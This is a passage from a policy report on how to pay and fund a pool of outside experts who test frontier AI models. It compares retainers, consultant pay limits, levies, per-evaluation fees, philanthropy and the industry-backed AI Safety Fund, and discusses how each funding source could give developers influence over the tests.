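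None of this directly tests why specialists agree to evaluate a model. A pool could collect better evidence at little cost by recording every refusal and asking whether a higher fee, another week or cover at work would have changed the answer. If most chemists who refused said they didn't have time, raising the daily rate would be a poor use of money.

### Retainers, special rates and payments to employers

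A retainer pays an expert to be available, even if the pool never calls her. The reserve in the earlier example needed nine virologists to be 90% sure of finding three, because each had an even chance of being free. If a retainer raised that chance to 80%, five would be enough. Five retainers at €3,000 each would cost €15,000 a year, and the reserve would have four fewer people to vet. The 80% is an assumption, realistic only if experts had to return the money when they refused a call without good reason.

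Existing rules make retainers difficult. US agencies set consultants' pay by the hour or day. The European Commission's *Online Manual*, which covers grant and project experts, rules out payment for tasks that officials haven't specifically assigned. It also calculates most fees to the nearest half day, which suits meetings better than 20-minute calls about a single answer. The Office of Personnel Management's pay limits don't apply to services an agency buys under a procurement contract, so an American pool could offer retainers that way.

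Retainers could also help keep experts independent. A pool might pay a chemist more if she agreed not to work for any developer whose models she could be asked to test. This would be expensive if she were in great demand, but sensible in a field with only four or five qualified people, where losing one could make a test impossible to staff.

A special pay scale would be easier for experts to understand. If Congress raised the consultant maximum by half, a specialist could earn about $945 a day, or $118 an hour. The increase would cost about $189,000 a year for a pool of 60 people who each worked ten days at the maximum rate, which is less than one salary at the top of CAISI's range. The obstacle is more legal and political than financial. Permanent staff might resent visitors who earned more per hour than they did, and other agencies would ask for the same exception. A developer could still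 outbid the new rate, but fewer experts would have to choose between public service and a much larger fee.

Paying employers would offset some of the cost of lending their experts. The Commission's contracts for grant experts do little to help, because the fee goes to the individual, who must get any permission her employer requires. An American agency can already reimburse a university for someone it borrows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations, which could suit experts whose employers keep paying them. Payments to employers should fund a replacement teacher, technician or doctor rather than go into the general budget.

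### Where the pay gap is likely to be decisive

The pay gap will probably determine whether an evaluation body can hire AI engineers full time. Developers want the same skills all year, and the estimated gap is too large for interesting work to offset in most cases. Some engineers will come for a year or two because they care about the work, so a public evaluator can still build a good team, but it should expect to replace people often.

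Security specialists are the group most likely to turn down even short tasks because of the pay gap. They can sell single days of work to AI developers and to many companies outside AI, and those who are self-employed have no university salary to rely on while they work for a public fee. Practising doctors may be in a similar position if they lose income when they close a clinic for the day. Doctors on a hospital salary may care more about who covers their shifts.

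Pay should matter less to most biologists and chemists, who often have a salary from a university or public laboratory and would earn a fee of €450 or $630 on top of it. It should matter more to those who have already learned to test AI models, because developers will pay for that experience. In very small fields such as radiochemistry, an employer's refusal or a missing clearance is more likely to keep someone away than the daily rate. How much pay matters to each group depends mostly on who else wants to hire them, and reliable figures on contractors' fees could change this ranking. Until a pool has those figures, it would do best to reserve any special rate for security specialists and spend what it can on replacement teaching for biologists.

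## Who should pay for the pool?

Someone has to pay for special daily rates and replacement teaching, and whoever does may expect a say in which experts the pool chooses or what they conclude. The money could come from taxpayers through an ordinary public budget, from philanthropists, or from developers. Developers could pay a levy (a compulsory charge set by rule and paid to a body they do not control), pay a fee for each evaluation, or contribute to a voluntary industry fund. It helps to start with the cost, because a source too small for a national laboratory might still be large enough for a pool.

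### What 200 experts would cost

If 200 experts each serve 20 days a year, the pool must pay for 4,000 days of work. At the usual American maximum for government consultants, about $630 a day, their fees would cost $2.52 million a year. At an assumed commercial rate of $200 an hour, or $1,600 a day, they would cost $6.4 million.

The remaining figures are also assumptions. Vetting at $5,000 a person would cost $1 million in the first year. A secretariat of ten people, at $200,000 each including pensions and office costs, would cost $2 million a year. If an expert's average task takes five days, the secretariat would arrange 800 appointments a year and check each one for conflicts of interest.

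| Item | Public rate | Commercial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' fees, 4,000 days | $2.52 million | $6.40 million |
| Vetting, first year | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Secretariat | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| Total, first year | $5.52 million | $9.40 million |
| Fees as a share of the total | 46% | 68% |

Expert fees are the largest item at both rates, but at the public rate the margin is small enough that three more staff would make the secretariat cost more than the experts. Vetting would cost more than the fees only if it exceeded $12,600 a person. Vetting also gets cheaper after the first year. If the pool had to vet only a fifth of its members each year, it would spend $200,000 a year on vetting.

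The cost per day depends heavily on how often evaluators use the pool. Secretariat and vetting cost $3 million in the first year whether members work 4,000 days or 1,000. At the public rate, a day of expert work therefore costs $1,380 at the higher usage and $3,630 at the lower. This weakens the argument that a reserve pays only for the days it needs.

The estimate leaves out travel, replacement teaching, laboratories, secure computers and the permanent staff who would run the tests. Some of these cost far more than the experts. The enlarged American centre proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up.

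### What governments spend now

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, FedScoop reports. A pool at the commercial rate would use up almost all of one year's funding. The $10 million is also a ceiling, because Congress set aside "up to" that amount for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, but "no less than" $55 million for AI research at NIST.

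The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for a federal AI security centre. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks this is too little. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew exactly how much the centre needed. The following month, he told a hearing that the right figure would be closer to $100 million.

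British spending is less certain. Associated Press reports that CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. Transformer earlier reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISSI's funding, which implies a little under $60 million. In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but didn't say over what period it would spend the money. The new funding is worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It would add about $54 million a year if spent over three years, or about $32 million a year over five.

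| Budget or proposal | Amount per year | Share a commercial-rate pool would take |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | 94% |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 47% |
| UK AISI, Associated Press comparison | About $80 million | 12% |
| Obernolte's estimate for CAISSI | About $100 million | 9% |
| Enlarged American centre | $67 million to $155 million | 6% to 14% |

CAISSI could not afford this pool without giving up most of its other work. UK AISI probably could, and so could an American centre with a budget close to what Obernolte wants.

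AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists H.R. 9363's introduction on 18 June and the committee's approval on 25 June, but no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Democratic control may help the larger figure, since Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment.

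Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't directly fund a pool of this size, because it only authorises spending and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate bill. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) also limits the centre to 15 technical experts on special pay. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove that limit, but withdrew it too. More usefully for a pool, the committee's text requires an annual report on gaps in the centre's staff, with recommendations on fellowships and other ways of using outside specialists. The Commerce Department could include a costed plan for a pool in the first report.

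### Five sources compared

| Source | Stability | Size | Payer's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Usually secure for a year at a time | Enough for laboratories as well as a pool | Politicians can direct the work or suppress results |
| Levy on developers | Lasts as long as the law, but income varies with what the levy charges | Potentially enough for both | Developers can lobby over the rate but can't refuse to pay |
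| Fee for each evaluation | Rises and falls with model releases | Enough for the tests themselves | Strong if the developer picks the expert, weaker if the pool does |
| Voluntary industry fund | Contributors can leave | Small so far | Depends on who writes the rules and chooses the experts |
| Philanthropy | Depends on a few donors | Enough for a pilot, perhaps a small pool | Donors can favour the risks they care about |

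Taxes are the obvious way to fund work that protects everybody, but public money is less steady than it looks. In May 2026, a House committee approved a spending bill that would cut science agencies, including NIST, by 31%, according to *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (Mondaq, 2026), though Mondaq expects negotiations with the Senate to soften the cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its own version in November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the year began. A stopgap law keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. If the same terms apply to the Commerce Department, CAISI has about $10 million a year for now, and a manager there could hardly promise a virologist work next summer.

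Public funding also exposes a pool to the kind of political pressure that CAISI has faced, and publicly funded bodies can still receive support from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, on top of £100 million of public money. The credits make sense there because the lab will use AI to detect biological threats, but a body that tested those companies' models should pay for its own access or have a legal right to it.

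Industry lobbying for a public tester is less worrying. The British trade association techUK says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more money for UK AISI, and OpenAI has asked American policymakers to support CAISI. Companies may want credible tests, or may prefer that taxpayers pay for them, but neither motive gives them control over the results.

A levy would protect the pool from the annual budget round if the law sent the money straight to the pool. If the money went to the treasury first, ministers could still withhold it. Legislators could exempt small companies and universities by borrowing the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a model. They would also have to decide whether to base the levy on revenue, spending or computing power, and developers would lobby for whichever cost them least. The US Food and Drug Administration has long charged drug companies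 fees for reviewing their products, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the companies negotiate with the agency before each renewal. Companies that are required to pay can therefore still influence the terms, though they can't stop paying in response to one bad finding.

Fees for each evaluation are easy to justify, because the company whose model needs testing pays for the test. In the 200-person pool, a task that needed three experts for ten days each would cost $48,000 at the commercial rate. The task's share of secretariat and vetting costs would add $22,500, for a total of $70,500, which is very little for a large developer. But the pool would earn no fees when developers weren't releasing models. If they brought it half as much work as it expected, fees would cover only half of its $3 million in fixed costs, and it might lose staff just before the next rush.

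A legal duty to undergo testing would make fee income more dependable. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed independent organisations. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. A pool could prevent fees from affecting its findings by assigning the experts itself, billing the developer in advance and keeping the money whatever the experts found.

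Philanthropy can move faster than any of these. A pilot with 30 experts, each working ten days at the commercial rate, would cost $480,000 in fees. Vetting them would add $150,000 and three staff $600,000, for a total of about $1.2 million. One foundation could pay for that without waiting for a law. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. This is a fair criticism, because the money depends on a few people's priorities. A donor worried about pandemics, for example, might fund 40 biologists but no experts on power stations. Donors may also own shares in AI developers, so a pool should ask them some of the same conflict-of-interest questions it asks its experts.

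### The AI Safety Fund

The best evidence on voluntary funding comes from the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Several philanthropists also contributed, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund had raised just over $10 million by December 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Even if the four companies had provided all of it, they would have paid an average of only about $2.5 million each. The whole sum would barely cover one year of the 200-person pool.

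The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals. Some of the money supports work that needs domain experts. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can do tasks that could lead to large-scale harm, and Nemesys Insights is running an uplift study on industrial control systems. FAR.AI and Apollo Research also received grants. Companies have paid for useful outside research through a common fund, but a research grant differs from an assignment to judge one contributor's unreleased model.

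The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first, with advice from a committee that included independent experts. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said the institute would also draw on the expertise of the forum's member companies. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum, which is the contributors' own industry body, took over. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. There is no public evidence that the forum has steered grants to suit its members, but a fund that assigned people to test those contributors' models would need a rule against handing control to their industry body.

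### The proposal for an AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, shortly after Meridian's announcement, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a larger successor. Their AI Assessment Fund would collect money from the leading developers, then choose and pay independent assessors, so that no developer hired its own. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it spends on data centres, processors and other lasting assets for general-purpose AI. Philanthropists could add to this. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding.

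An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think this would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, including a record of probing models for weaknesses and good internal security. It would approve testing methods and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie base their case for this arrangement on financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

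Under the proposal, each company would pay an estimated $10 million to $50 million, or about 0.05% of annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. But this estimate uses all of a company's capital spending, whereas the proposal charges only the part related to general-purpose AI, so the real contributions would be smaller.

Spending has since grown so much that the range is now too low. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.05%, they would owe about $363 million, an average of $91 million each. The spending total again includes everything the companies build or buy, such as warehouses, offices and data centres for ordinary cloud services. If only a quarter of it counted as general-purpose AI, the four would owe about $91 million in total, still nearly ten times the cost of the 200-person pool.

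The problem is therefore how contributions are calculated, not the size of the fund. A data centre may train AI models one month and run a bank's software the next, and its owner would have a reason to call it ordinary business. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power, and rent is not capital spending. A company that trained one of the most powerful models on rented machines could owe less than the company that owns them. It would be fairer to count what a developer spends on computing, whether it rents or buys. Tying contributions to capital spending would also make the fund's income volatile. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their contributions would have risen by roughly $158 million in one year and could fall as fast if the building boom ended.

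### Does pooling the money remove influence?

Koivula and Tlaie argue that a common fund cuts the commercial tie between a company and its assessor. It does cut the most direct tie, because a developer that never awards contracts can't withhold one from an assessor who criticises its model. But contributors would have at least three other ways to put pressure on the fund.

Companies that fund the pool voluntarily could stop paying. If four companies contributed equally, the fund would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and its managers would know this when they read a draft that could damage a contributor. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but the heaviest penalty a voluntary group can impose is expulsion, which would hardly deter a company that wants to stop paying.

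They could also shape the rules, because industry would advise the fund's administrator and help to develop its standards for assessors and methods. If the standards required three years' experience of testing advanced models, most people who qualified would have worked with developers, and most university virologists would not qualify. The list of assessors would then suit the contributors without anyone having interfered with a test. Pooling would not prevent this kind of influence, because it comes from interests that all the companies share, such as cheap tests and few delays.

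A developer could pay for the pool in full and still refuse access to its model, or grant it too late. Public funding would not remove this problem. Under H.R. 9363, a tax-funded centre would test American companies' models through voluntary agreements. The centre could publish its own assessments, but it would need a company's consent to reveal information that the company had supplied, so the company would still decide what taxpayers learned about some of the most important details.

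Defenders of the fund can reasonably reply that it should be judged against current practice, in which developers often choose and pay their own evaluators. A pooled fund would end that. A company that left in anger a few weeks after an unwelcome report would do so publicly, and its competitors and customers would notice. Rotation would keep assessors from growing dependent on one company. Beyond funding, Koivula and Tlaie call for sufficient access, strong governance and, in the longer run, liability laws that give companies their own reasons to want rigorous tests.

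The reply is a good argument against direct payment but a much weaker one against a levy, which has the same advantages and also obliges companies to pay. The fund's main advantage over a levy is that companies could start it without waiting for a legislature. This is useful while bills such as H.R. 9363 sit in Congress, provided that leaving the fund is expensive. Contributors could make a non-refundable payment covering three years in advance. A pool costs so little compared with what the companies could contribute that the fund could keep several years' costs in reserve, so one company's departure would not threaten its work. Each contributor should also sign an access agreement when it pays.

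If a legislature is willing to act, it would be better to fund the experts' fees and the tests through a levy on developers, and the secretariat and vetting from a public budget. The public share would be about $3 million in the first year and $2.2 million a year after that, which is small enough to survive most budget cuts and sufficient to keep the list of experts ready if the levy fell short. The law would also have to give the pool's experts a right of access to models, because otherwise a developer could pay the levy and still refuse to be tested.
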